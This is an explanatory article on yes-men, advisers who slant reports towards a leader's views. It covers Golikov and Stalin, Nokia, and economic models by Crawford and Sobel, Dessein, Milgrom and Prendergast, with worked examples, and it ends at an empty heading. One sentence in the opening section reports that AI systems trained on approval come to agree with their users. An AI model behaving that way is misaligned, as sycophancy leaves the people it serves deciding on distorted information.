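# Yes-men in organisations: how advisers who tell leaders what they want to hear distort decisions

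## What yes-men are and how advice enters a decision

A yes-man is an adviser who shifts his report towards what he thinks the leader already believes or wants. The leader receives the advice, makes the decision and usually judges the adviser as well; economists' papers call him the principal, the manager or the receiver. In everyday speech "yes-man" is an insult that suggests a weak character. Since the 1980s economists have studied the possibility that sensible people with ordinary ambitions will slant their advice this way when their position rewards it, and that leaders then decide on worse information than they think they have. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently begun studying the problem too, because AI systems trained on people's approval come to agree with their users.

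Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence in 1940 and 1941, had to tell Stalin what he made of reports of a German build-up that were arriving from across Europe and from Japan. He knew that Stalin firmly believed Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union until he had dealt with Britain. *What Stalin Knew*, Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's book of the same name, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940–41. Golikov suppressed or altered reporting that did not suit Stalin's preconceptions, and he prospered. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin dismissed Proskurov in July 1940, and the regime shot him in October 1941.

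Golikov did report the number of German divisions near the border as it rose from 70 to 107, but he distorted the conclusion. As late as May 1941 he forecast that Germany would move next against Britain, in Gibraltar, North Africa and the Near East, and according to a HistoryNet review of Murphy's book, he dismissed the invasion warnings as British or German disinformation. He may have believed some of this, since German deception supported the same view and not every troop movement in the east meant an attack. A braver man might not have changed anything either. Many true warnings still reached Stalin, and Steury holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring them. The episode is therefore good evidence of what an adviser may face, but weak evidence of how much harm his agreement does.

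Penalties milder than a firing squad seem to be enough to make people mislead their leaders. INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, an article on the decline of the Finnish phone maker, includes the complaint that "Top management was directly lied to". A leader who is misled can also withhold bad news from others out of fear, as Nokia's top managers did. They knew that their operating system, Symbian, was inferior to Apple's, but feared that investors, suppliers and customers would leave if they admitted it.

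### Three people who are not yes-men

Calling Golikov a yes-man implies that he would have told a different leader something else. In principle, this can be tested by keeping the facts fixed, changing the leader's opinion and seeing whether the report changes with it. The adviser's conformity is how far his report moves from his own best estimate towards the leader's opinion. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) measured conformity in a laboratory experiment with an index that runs from 0, for a worker who keeps his opinion after learning the manager's, to 1, for a worker who adopts the manager's opinion entirely. On such a scale, an adviser who privately expects a project to cost 16 million, but tells a leader who expects 10 million that it will cost 12 million, scores two thirds.

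A flatterer can tell a general that he is a genius and still report the correct number of enemy divisions. Robin and colleagues recount that in 1964 the psychologist Edward Jones distinguished "opinion conformity" from "other-enhancement", which is praise of the person one hopes to please. Both are forms of ingratiation, or making oneself liked. Robin and colleagues studied conformity on matters such as artistic taste, where the firm's profit need not depend on the answer. The yes-man who distorts decisions slants a report about something the leader is going to act on.

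Some advisers mislead a leader because they want a different decision. A division head who would like a bigger factory overstates demand whether the chief executive is hopeful or gloomy, and may contradict him flatly. Economists have written a great deal about such advisers, and Sobel (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, states one of the basic questions as "How credible can communication be?" The speaker loses nothing by making such claims, so a listener has to ask what the speaker stands to gain before believing him. A yes-man, by contrast, may have nothing to gain from the decision itself, but he cares how the leader judges him.

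A yes-man is hardest to distinguish from an honest adviser who agrees because the leader is right, or because the leader's opinion is itself evidence. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a subordinate cannot ignore the information in a superior's instruction, even when his own evidence contradicts it. If a chief engineer who has built bridges for thirty years expects the next one to cost 10 million, his junior has good reason to move his own estimate some way towards that figure. Cummins and Nyman (2013) accordingly describe yes-men as people whose investment decisions "excessively agree with preconceived notions". The word "excessively" is essential to this description, and working out how much agreement is excessive takes a little arithmetic.

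### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a leader expects a project to cost 10 million. This is his prior, what he believes before new information arrives. An engineer then reviews the plans and estimates 16 million. Her estimate is a signal, a noisy piece of private information about the true cost. The weight each figure deserves depends on how far off it tends to be. Statisticians measure this by the variance, the average squared error. Precision is one divided by the variance. If both estimates typically miss by about 2 million, each has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25.

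The belief that results from combining the prior with the signal is the posterior. Where neither estimate leans systematically high or low, and the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the rule is short:

posterior estimate = (p × prior + q × signal) / (p + q)

Here p is the precision of the prior and q is the precision of the signal. If the two are equal, the posterior is the average, 13 million. If the engineer's estimate is four times as precise as the leader's, it gets four fifths of the weight and the posterior is 14.8 million. If the leader's is four times as precise, the posterior is 11.2 million.

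The precisions also add up, so two estimates with a precision of 0.25 each produce a posterior with a precision of 0.5, and the typical error falls from 2 million to about 1.4 million. The leader pays the engineer for this reduction in error, but gets it only if the engineer's mistakes are independent of his own.

People do not follow the rule very closely. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) had respondents revise their estimates after seeing an adviser's, and they tended to give their own opinion more weight. A leader with this habit might hear 16 and move only to 12, even though the engineer's figure is as good as his own.

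An adviser can also mislead a leader without distorting anything. Suppose the engineer's own finding is 16, but he knows that the leader expects 10 and respects the leader's judgement as much as his own. His best estimate is then 13, and he can truthfully give that as the project's cost. But if the leader treats the 13 as independent evidence and averages it with his 10, he gets 11.5 and has counted his own opinion twice. To avoid this, the engineer can report 16 and leave the averaging to the leader, or report 13 and explain that it already includes the leader's view. With these numbers, agreement becomes excessive when the engineer's all-things-considered answer drops below 13. On an index like the one Robin and colleagues used, the honest move from 16 to 13 would count as half-way ingratiation. That matters less for opinions about art than it would for the cost of a bridge.

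### Agreement without information

Now suppose the engineer says 10 million because the leader expects 10 million. He would have said the same if his own work had yielded 8, 16 or 30 million. The leader can't learn anything about the cost from an answer that doesn't depend on what the engineer found. A leader who understood this would keep his earlier estimate of 10 million, with a typical error of 2 million.

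A leader who mistakes the echo for independent work also keeps his estimate at 10 million, but he becomes more confident in it. He adds the precisions, gets 0.5, and thinks his typical error is 1.4 million. With five such advisers, the precision rises to 1.5 and the supposed error falls to about 0.8 million. If the firm cannot afford the project above 14 million, the leader should put the chance of exceeding that limit at about one in 44 on his prior alone. After five echoes, he puts it at about one in two million. A single honest report of 16 million would instead have raised it from one in 44 to nearly one in four.

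Real people make a milder version of this mistake even when someone has told them where the agreement comes from. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked participants to estimate the calories in foods, state their confidence, and then revise after seeing three other people's estimates. On half the trials, a heading on the screen told them that the three came at random from a pool of 100 earlier estimates, and on the other half that they came from those closest to the participant's own first guess. According to passages from the paper in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, advice raised confidence only when participants were told it came from the closest estimates. They also bet on their own accuracy more often with that advice, 58% against 42%, even though they judged more accurately with the random advice.

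The advisers in this experiment were not yes-men, because they made their guesses without knowing whom they would advise. The experimenters' selection produced the agreement that deference produces in an office. Counting calories for a small bonus is also very different from running a company. Still, the participants felt surer even though a notice on the screen had told them about the selection, and a leader among yes-men usually gets no such warning. If leaders also share the habit that Yaniv found in 2004, they change their minds too little when advisers disagree, as well as being too reassured when advisers agree.

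Most conformity is presumably partial, and partial conformity need not destroy any information. Suppose the leader's opinion is 10, and he knows that his adviser always reports the midpoint between that opinion and the adviser's own finding. The leader can then work out from a report of 13 that the finding was 16. He cannot do this if he does not know how far the adviser has moved towards his opinion, or if the adviser has moved the whole way and reports 10 whatever the finding was.

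### Organisation theorists before the formal models

Theorists of organisations had noticed both slanted advice and the correction for it well before economists modelled either. Their earlier concern was that information can be lost even when nobody shades the truth. Herbert Simon, in 1947 and again with James March in 1958, asked how an organisation can gather information and pass it around tolerably well when its members have limited powers of reasoning. March then turned to conflicts of interest, and in a 1962 paper he described the business firm as a political coalition and the executive as a political broker. According to the economist Robert Gibbons, once a student of March's, Simon asked why organisations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less so. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, thinks organisations can be both, but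 finds March's question more useful for understanding real firms.

In *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation*, Cyert, March and Starbuck (1961) tested two hypotheses in the laboratory about how biased information affects the final decision, one of them concerning estimates of costs and sales. Two years later, Richard Cyert and March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* that when different parts of an organisation hold different pieces of the relevant information, people can be expected to slant what they pass on in order to steer the decision. They called this "communication bias" and held that nobody could reasonably introduce the idea without its "obvious corollary", "interpretive adjustment". This adjustment, or discounting, happens when the listener knows that the speaker is slanting the information and corrects for it.

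Their employee who slants information is more like the division head with his factory than like Golikov, because he wants to influence the decision. But their idea that people adjust for bias also applies to yes-men. Gibbons reads the passage as a forerunner of the economic models of signalling and strategic advice developed in the following decades. That reading is fair, though a verbal account cannot determine how much of the bias the adjustment removes. March did not expect it to remove all of it. In 1981 he wrote that information in organisations has "considerably less value" than it might if strategic considerations were less pervasive. Oliver Williamson, who had studied at Carnegie and drew on March, had already called distortion-free exchange inside firms "a fiction" in 1975.

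Long chains of command make the slant harder to correct. In the cost example, suppose a site engineer finds that the cost is 16 million, but everyone knows the chief executive expects 10. If each of four people in the chain, beginning with the engineer, moves the figure a third of the remaining way towards 10, it falls to 14, then 12.7, 11.8 and 11.2. Nobody has told a very large lie, but the final figure is 4.8 million below what the engineer found. A chief executive who corrects only for the manager who reports to him gets back to 11.8 and believes he has allowed for the slant.

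Nearly everything economists have since written on the subject deals with two remaining questions. The first is why advisers conform at all, when the leader would decide better with the truth and ought to be willing to pay for it. Prendergast (1993) gave the best-known explanation in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, arguing that firms end up rewarding agreement when nobody can check the adviser's answer. The second is whether a leader who knows that his advisers conform can correct for it, or whether the information is already lost by the time the report reaches him.

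## Advisers who want a different decision

Economists first worked out how far a leader can correct for slanted advice by studying advisers like the division head who overstates demand because he wants a bigger factory. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) asks what a leader can learn from a better-informed adviser whose interests differ from hers. The adviser can say anything without penalty and cannot prove any of it, which economists call cheap talk. Sometimes the listener has no reason to believe any of it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, when every applicant will claim to be good. If the two sides want exactly the same thing, they can talk freely. The division head is somewhere in between, because he wants a factory larger than the leader would choose but not so large that half of it stands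 idle.

### Why the exact truth is not credible

Suppose the right size for the factory lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and every size on the scale is equally likely. The division head finds out the right size exactly, while the leader knows only the scale. She wants to build the right size. He wants to build the right size plus a fixed amount b, and both of them know b. Each loses the square of the distance between the factory they get and the one they want, so a miss twice as large hurts four times as much. If the right size is t and the leader builds a:

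leader's loss = (a − t)²

adviser's loss = (a − t − b)²

Suppose the division head wants to build 0.1 larger than the right size, so b is 0.1, and he finds that the right size is 0.5. If the leader builds whatever he reports, he will report 0.6. She knows his bias, so she might subtract 0.1 from every report, but then he would report 0.7 and still get 0.6. Whatever amount she subtracts, he can add that amount plus 0.1 to the right size.

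A leader can correct for an adviser's slant if he always slants his reports by the same rule and she knows that rule. But the division head works out how she will read his report before he chooses what to say, so she cannot recover his exact finding.

He can still be believed if he is vague. Suppose he says only "small" or "large", and both understand that "small" means below some cut c. The leader will build the middle of whichever range he names, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. He has no reason to misuse the words if, when the right size is exactly c, the two factories are equally far from the one he wants:

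c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the cut between "small" and "large" is at 0.3. The leader builds 0.15 when she hears "small" and 0.65 when she hears "large". A division head who finds that the right size is 0.28 would like 0.38. If he exaggerates, he gets 0.65, which is 0.27 too much for him. If he tells the truth, he gets 0.15, which is only 0.23 too little, so he tells the truth. He stays honest because the jump from 0.15 to 0.65 is so large, and a finer vocabulary would make the jumps smaller.

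He can credibly use at most two messages. The same condition must hold at every cut, so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Three ranges would need at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale that is only 1 long. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so at a bias of 0.25 or more the leader can't learn anything from him. Because the ranges widen, she also learns least from claims in the direction the adviser favours. "Large" places the right size within a range 0.7 wide, compared with 0.3 for "small".

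The truth falls in a range of width w with probability w, and when it does, guessing the middle of the range gives an average squared error of w²/12. Her expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any advice it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so even advice limited to two vague words reduces her expected loss by more than 60%.

In this model, the leader's factories are too large in some cases and too small in others, but they are the right size on average, so she is not fooled. The harm comes from the information the adviser cannot credibly convey, and it affects him too. His expected loss is hers plus b², or about 0.041. If he could commit in advance to reporting the exact figure, his loss would be only 0.01. But a promise to do so is itself cheap talk, and the leader cannot rely on it because once he knows the right size, he will want to report a slightly larger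 one.

Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this coarse form under far more general assumptions than a uniform scale and squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands. One weakness of the model is that it has several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In one of them, the adviser's messages carry no information and the leader ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that before the adviser learns the truth both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. That makes it a natural choice, though an adviser and a leader who have stopped listening to each other may not reach it.

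### Letting the adviser decide

The leader could also hand the decision over. The division head would then build a factory 0.1 too large every time, and her loss would be b², or 0.01. That is a third of what she loses by listening to him and deciding herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a leader prefers to delegate to a better-informed adviser as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Calculations for the factory example show how the comparison changes with the bias:

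| Adviser's bias (b) | Most messages he can credibly use | Leader's loss if she decides on his advice | Leader's loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

When the bias falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss from delegation falls a hundredfold, but the loss from relying on advice falls only about ninefold, because even a slight conflict of interest makes communication much less informative. Delegation becomes worse than deciding without advice when b² exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29, and by then the advice is already worthless. So in this example the leader does best either by letting the adviser decide or by deciding without him, never by listening to his advice and then deciding herself.

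Whether she should hand him the decision depends on her own uncertainty as well as his bias. If she knew the right size to within a range 0.2 wide, she could build the middle of that range and lose only 0.0033. She would lose more by handing the decision to an adviser with a bias of 0.1.

Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) point out in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* that the leader can do a little better than full delegation by setting a limit. In the factory example the best limit is 0.9, which reduces her loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. Dessein found, however, that keeping a veto typically makes the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has to consider what she will accept, so his proposal becomes another message she has to interpret.

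Many leaders still listen to biased advisers and keep the decision, and they may have good reasons. One is that real decisions are often a plain yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, consider cases such as a loan officer who earns a reward for each completed loan and a bank that makes the final decision. The officer cannot exaggerate by degrees when he can only recommend acceptance or rejection. They find that if his bias is small, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions, and that advice is better if the leader has some information of her own. However, Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that on Crawford and Sobel's sliding scale, a leader who has her own evidence may get less informative advice.

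The comparison also depends on how much the adviser knows. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's result for a leader who can limit the precision of the expert's information without seeing it herself. In the factory example, suppose she lets the division head commission only a rough survey, which places the right size in one of five equal bands. If it falls in the middle band, his best guess is 0.5 and he wants 0.6. She will choose 0.5 if he tells the truth and 0.7 if he claims the next band up. Both are 0.1 from what he wants, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. Her loss is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033, a third of her loss from delegating to a perfectly informed adviser. She does better with the less informed adviser because he can tell her everything he knows. The adviser may also choose what to find out, and Deimen and Szalay (2017) identified conditions under which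 he then gathers information equally useful to both sides and communication outperforms delegation.

Leaders in the laboratory don't follow Dessein's advice very closely. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 people in Amsterdam play managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them both players wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The probability of the fourth was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session.

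Managers who had to delegate could still exclude projects. They left all three projects open in 66% of decisions when the likelihood of conflict was 25%, compared with 14% and 13% at the two higher levels, which roughly fits the theory. But when managers could choose between delegating and listening, their choices showed no significant consistent trend as conflict became more likely.

Listening to workers also worked better than the simplest equilibria predict. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers may be enough to sustain this, because even calculating workers then benefit from keeping their messages informative. But a leader who keeps control has not necessarily found the advice good. Dessein and Holden (2021) describe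 experiments in which people delegate too little and give up expected earnings to hold on to decisions.

### The cost of persuasion

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser sends his message without effort, but employees who want something from a leader may work on their case for weeks. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, traced the problem to ordinary employment contracts, which usually do not compensate people for what happens after they are hired. If changing jobs is difficult, decisions about postings, budgets and promotions matter a lot to an employee, and he will use working time to sway whoever makes them. Economists call this effort influence activity. Some of it produces useful information, but the firm pays wages for all the time it takes.

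Suppose a promotion is worth 20,000 to whichever of five candidates gets it, while the firm would gain only 3,000 from choosing the best candidate over the longest-serving one. If each candidate spends 2,000 worth of working time on campaigning, the firm loses 10,000 to gain 3,000. It would do better to promote by seniority and tell everyone so. More generally, Milgrom concluded that firms should limit decision-makers' discretion, especially where a decision matters a great deal to the employees and little to the organisation.

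Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea together from 1988. Their paper *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (1990) uses both kinds of cost to explain how people organise economic activity. A leader can reduce influence costs by making herself hard to reach, or by announcing that she will not reopen a question. Powell (2011), in *Essays in Organizational Economics*, argues that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to influence activities. He adds that if complex decisions attract more lobbying, this may partly explain why firms with poorer management practices also perform worse. On that reading, some of these firms' clumsy rules are a sensible defence, and removing them would not make the firms more productive.

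People with a stake in a decision often know something about it, so a leader who refuses to hear from them can lose useful information. If she won't see the division head, she avoids his lobbying, but he may be the only person who has counted the orders. This theory does not require anyone to flatter her or agree with her. A candidate for promotion might do so if he thought it would work, but he might equally collect credentials or a job offer from a rival firm.

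### Recommending what the leader will accept

An adviser can rank every project as the leader does and still recommend the wrong one. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) studied an adviser who disagrees with the leader only in that he always wants her to approve a project, while she might do better to keep her money. A division manager is in this position if he gets nothing when the board rejects every investment.

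In their example, the first project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The adviser knows the values and the leader does not. If the leader chooses a project, both of them get its value. If she rejects both projects, the adviser gets nothing and she keeps a status quo worth, say, 5.2 to her.

Suppose the adviser honestly names the better project. He names the first only when it is worth 7, so the leader accepts it. He names the second whenever the first is worth 1. The second is then worth 5 on average, so she refuses it in favour of her alternative, which is worth 5.2. An adviser who knows this will stop being honest and name the first project even when it is worth 1, because 1 is better than the nothing he gets if she refuses.

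Partly dishonest advice can survive. The adviser names the better project except when the first is worth 1 and the second 4. He then names the first a third of the time, although both he and the leader would prefer the second. Che and colleagues call this pandering. It makes his recommendations of the second project slightly more selective, so its average value when he recommends it rises to exactly 5.2. The leader always accepts the first project when he recommends it, and accepts the second a quarter of the time. Without pandering, she would never accept a recommendation of the second project.

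The leader sees through the pandering but is still worse off for it. She gets 5.75 on average, but would get 6 if she let the adviser choose. She would get about 6.08 if she could commit in advance to accepting the second project a quarter of the time, because the adviser could then be honest without losing by it. A better status quo can also hurt her. As its value rises from 5 to 5.5, her expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.5, because the adviser has to pander more to persuade her. Above 5.5, he cannot persuade her at all.

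This adviser is closer to a yes-man than the division head is, because he shapes his recommendation around what the leader believes. But he panders towards the first project, even though she favours the second before he speaks, since it is worth 5 on average and the first is worth 4. He does this because the first project looks better once an adviser has recommended it.

### An adviser with no stake in the decision

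All these models assume the adviser's bias rather than explain it. Crawford and Sobel take b as given, and if b is zero, full honesty becomes credible. Golikov is hard to fit into these models. He had no obvious reason to want the Soviet Union less ready for an invasion than Stalin would have wanted it, had Stalin known the facts. An adviser who wanted the same decision as Stalin in every situation, and cared about nothing else, would have told him about the German divisions.

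The division head also slants his advice, but towards his own preference. A yes-man slants his towards the leader's opinion, so the size of the slant depends on how wrong she is. If she expects a cost of 10 million and he moves his estimate two thirds of the way towards hers, he lowers a finding of 10.3 million by only 0.2 million, but a finding of 16 million by 4 million. A leader can allow for a division head who always asks for 0.1 too much, whereas a yes-man does the most damage when she is badly mistaken.

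The loss from delegating the decision would not be predictable either. An adviser who cares only about the leader's opinion of him might decide well on his own, provided she did not judge his decision by what she would have done. If she did, he would have every reason to choose what she would have chosen, including her mistakes. Economists needed a model like Prendergast's to explain why she might judge him that way and why a firm would base his pay on her judgement. In such a model, an adviser with no bias of his own learns to guess what his superior thinks.

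## Prendergast's 1993 model: rewarding agreement when nobody can check the answer

The worker in Prendergast's model has no stake in the decision and cares about his pay and how hard he has to work for it. The firm wants him to find something out, such as the value of a small company it might buy. A careful answer takes effort that nobody can see, so the firm has to reward him for something it can observe. Prendergast showed that if the firm relies on a superior's opinion of the worker's answer, the reward that makes him work also gives him a reason to tell her what she already thinks.

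### Judging work by opinion

Economists use the term subjective evaluation when a firm judges an employee by the evaluator's opinion because no objective measure of the work exists. Prendergast and Topel begin *Favoritism in Organizations* by observing that firms rarely have objective measures of performance and rely on judgement instead. Even firms that can count output use judgement a good deal. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of arc-welding equipment, became famous for piece rates, which pay a worker for each item he makes. Yet in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus that depended on managers' opinions of qualities such as his cooperation and dependability.

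An adviser's work is harder to measure than a factory worker's. If the firm decides against buying the small company, nobody learns what the purchase would have earned. If it buys the company, the results come in over years, and by then they also reflect the economy, the new managers and many decisions the adviser had no part in. The firm's profit depends on whether he was right, but he may have left before anybody can tell.

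Some advice can be tested objectively. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013), in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, give the example of a pharmaceutical firm trying to work out the composition of a safe and effective drug. Clinical trials show whether the firm came close enough, even if nobody learns what the perfect drug would have been, so it can reward its researchers for success in the trials. In Prendergast's model the firm has no such test, at least not in time to set anyone's pay.

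### Paying for closeness

The worker's superior has a noisy estimate of her own. According to de Bettignies and Zabojnik, the worker in Prendergast's model earns his reward when his report is close enough to that estimate. If both are trying to estimate the same thing, this gives him a reason to work carefully, because careful work brings his answer closer to the truth and usually closer to hers too.

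In an invented example of how the reward works, an analyst and his leader both value the small company. The analyst's careful valuation typically misses by 1 million, which gives an error variance of 1 when the figures are in millions. The leader's valuation is equally accurate. Their errors are independent, and before either of them looked, no value seemed more likely than any other. If the analyst reports his finding honestly, the gap between his figure and hers contains both errors, so its square averages 1 + 1 = 2. A careless valuation typically misses by 2 million, so its error variance is 4 and the average squared gap rises to 4 + 1 = 5.

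Now suppose the firm cuts the analyst's salary by 1,000 for each unit of squared gap, so he loses 1,000 when the two valuations differ by 1 million and 4,000 when they differ by 2 million. Careless work then costs him 5,000 on average and careful work costs him 2,000. If he would do the extra work for 2,000, he will work carefully, because that saves him 3,000. He will also report his finding honestly, because all he knows about the leader's valuation is that it is probably near the true value, and his finding is his best guess of the true value.

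So far the firm has solved its problem. It gets careful work and an honest report, even if it never learns what the company is worth. When the leader averages the two valuations, the variance of her error falls from 1 to 0.5.

### A hint of what the leader thinks

People who work together usually have some idea of each other's opinions. Suppose the analyst has heard the leader talk about the company in a meeting, and guesses from her remarks that she values it at 16 million. This hint typically misses her actual figure by 1 million, so it too has a variance of 1. His own careful finding is 10 million. (A difference of 6 million would be very rare with errors this small, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

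The analyst loses money according to how far his report is from the leader's figure, so what he needs to know is what she thinks the company is worth. His own finding can miss her figure because he is wrong or because she is. As a guide to her opinion it therefore has a variance of 2, and a precision of 0.5. The hint has a precision of 1. He combines them by the usual rule, weighting each by its precision:

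report = (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 16) / (0.5 + 1) = 14

He gives his own finding a third of the weight and the hint two thirds. He would make the same report if he were rewarded for coming "close enough" to her figure, because on a bell curve that figure is most likely to be near the middle.

Part of this move is legitimate, because the hint also contains information about the company. The hint has a variance of 2 as an estimate of the company's true value, compared with 1 for the analyst's own finding. An analyst who only wanted to be right would therefore give the hint a third of the weight and say 12 million, so the other 2 million of the move is conformity.

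### What the leader can recover

The leader may understand all of this. Suppose her own valuation is 15 million, and she knows both how good the analyst's information usually is and what his pay makes him do. She can tell that the 14 is one third finding and two thirds hint. If she also knew that the hint was 16, she could work out his finding exactly. She does not know what impression he took away from the meeting, so the best she can do is to put her own 15 in its place:

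recovered finding = 3 × 14 − 2 × 15 = 12

He actually found 10 million. The hint was 1 million too high, and her calculation always gives his finding plus twice the error in the hint. Doubling an error multiplies its variance by four, so the recovered figure has an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 1 for the finding itself.

Her own valuation has a precision of 1 and the recovered figure adds only 0.2, so the variance of her final estimate is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. It would have been 0.5 if he had told her his finding, and 1 if she had never asked him. Measured this way, his conformity destroys two thirds of the value of his advice, even though she knows exactly what he is doing. An analyst who gave his honest best estimate, with a third of the weight on the hint, would do much less harm, because she could then get her variance down to 0.56.

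She gives the recovered estimate of 12 million a sixth of the weight and her own estimate of 15 million the rest, so she settles on 14.5 million. If she had heard an honest estimate of 10 million, she would have settled on 12.5 million. If the seller is asking for 13.5 million, she now buys a company she would otherwise have turned down.

A leader who trusted the analyst would take the 14 at face value, average it with her own 15, and also get 14.5. Correcting for the slant moves the analyst's figure further from the leader's, but it also makes that figure less precise, so she should give it less weight. In this example the two adjustments cancel exactly, however good or bad the hint is. Discounting therefore doesn't improve the leader's estimate, but it does give her a better idea of how wrong she might be. The leader who discounts puts the chance that the company is worth less than 13.5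 million at about 14%, while the trusting leader puts it at about 8%.

Checking the analyst's record would not easily expose him either. If someone later established the true value of every company he had looked at, his reports would typically turn out to have missed by 1 million, just as his unaltered findings would have. The hint brings in some of the leader's knowledge along with her mistakes, and when the two of them are equally good at valuing companies, the gain and the loss balance. But he now tends to be wrong in the same cases as she is, which are the cases in which she needed him.

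The better the hint, the less she learns from him:

| Typical error of the hint | Weight on the analyst's own finding | Average squared gap between his report and her valuation | Error variance of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 million | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 million | 1/9 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The firm pays the analyst according to the gap in the third column, so his measured performance improves as his advice gets worse. An analyst who knows the leader's valuation exactly gets a perfect score by repeating it, which gives her no new information.

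### Effort or honesty

The hint also weakens the analyst's reason to work. With it, even a careless analyst can reduce the average squared gap to 0.83, and a careful one can reduce it to 0.67. At 1,000 per unit, careful work now saves him about 167 instead of 3,000, which is too little to justify 2,000 worth of his time. So he does a careless valuation, puts five sixths of the weight on the hint, and leaves the leader with a variance of 0.97, barely better than if she had not asked him.

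The firm could make disagreement cost the analyst much more, and above 12,000 per unit careful work is worthwhile again. But he still wants to match the leader's figure, so he puts the same two thirds of the weight on the hint, and her variance is 0.83.

The firm could also stop rewarding closeness and pay him a flat salary. He would then have no financial reason to be careful, but also no reason to slant his report. Suppose he still does the careless valuation, out of habit or professional pride, and reports it truthfully. The leader combines his finding, which has a variance of 4, with her own, which has a variance of 1, and gets an estimate with a variance of 0.80.

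| How the firm pays the analyst | His work | His report | Error variance of her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | Careless | Honest | 0.80 |
| 1,000 off per unit of squared gap | Careless | Conforming | 0.97 |
| More than 12,000 off per unit | Careful | Conforming | 0.83 |
| Unattainable ideal | Careful | Honest | 0.50 |

Here the flat salary gives the best result the firm can get, and it also saves the 2,000 the firm would have to pay the analyst for his extra trouble. Prendergast concluded from this trade-off between effort and honesty that firms may do best to forgo incentive contracts altogether, to keep their workers honest. On this view, a firm that pays its analysts a plain salary may understand its problem better than one that pays them bonuses. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, describe the same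 trade-off but claim that a well-designed contract can remove it.

The flat salary isn't always better for the leader. If the hint typically missed by 2 million, a large enough bonus would give the leader a variance of 0.67, which is better than the flat salary's 0.80. The bonus would also be better if the analyst did very poor work or learned nothing without one. In the example, an honest finding is worth more than a careful but conforming report only if the finding's error variance is below 5.

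The benefit of a bonus is also limited. Even if it were so large that the analyst worked until he knew the company's exact value, he would still mix the truth half and half with the hint, because he wants to match the leader's valuation, which is not exactly right. Her variance would be 0.5, the same as with an honest analyst who typically misses by 1 million.

Prendergast found that conformity causes a loss even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay and not about how much it varies. This loss is separate from the usual problem with incentive pay, which is that workers who dislike risk want extra money for accepting a bonus that depends partly on luck, so the firm uses weaker incentives than it would like. A risk-neutral worker does not require that extra money. In the example, a careful analyst loses 8,000 on average when the rate is 12,000 per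 unit, and the firm can leave him no worse off by adding 8,000 to his basic salary. The firm can therefore make his incentives as strong as it likes at no extra cost, but it still gets a report based two-thirds on the hint.

So far the analyst has received the hint without working for it. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the model, considers what happens if he can work to improve it. Suppose he has done his careful valuation and has time for one more task. Halving the typical error of his own finding would reduce the average squared gap from 0.67 to 0.56, while halving the error of the hint would reduce it to 0.22. The second task pays him four times as much as the first, but it leaves the leader with less information than she had before. He would then put some of the effort that the firm is paying for into studying the leader.

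If a firm has several analysts, it can compare each report with the others as well as with the leader's view. This reduces the influence of any one person's opinion, but according to Overcoming Bias it creates a similar temptation. Analysts now gain by finding out what their colleagues will say, so the leader may receive reports that agree closely because the analysts talked to each other beforehand.

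### Who ends up deciding

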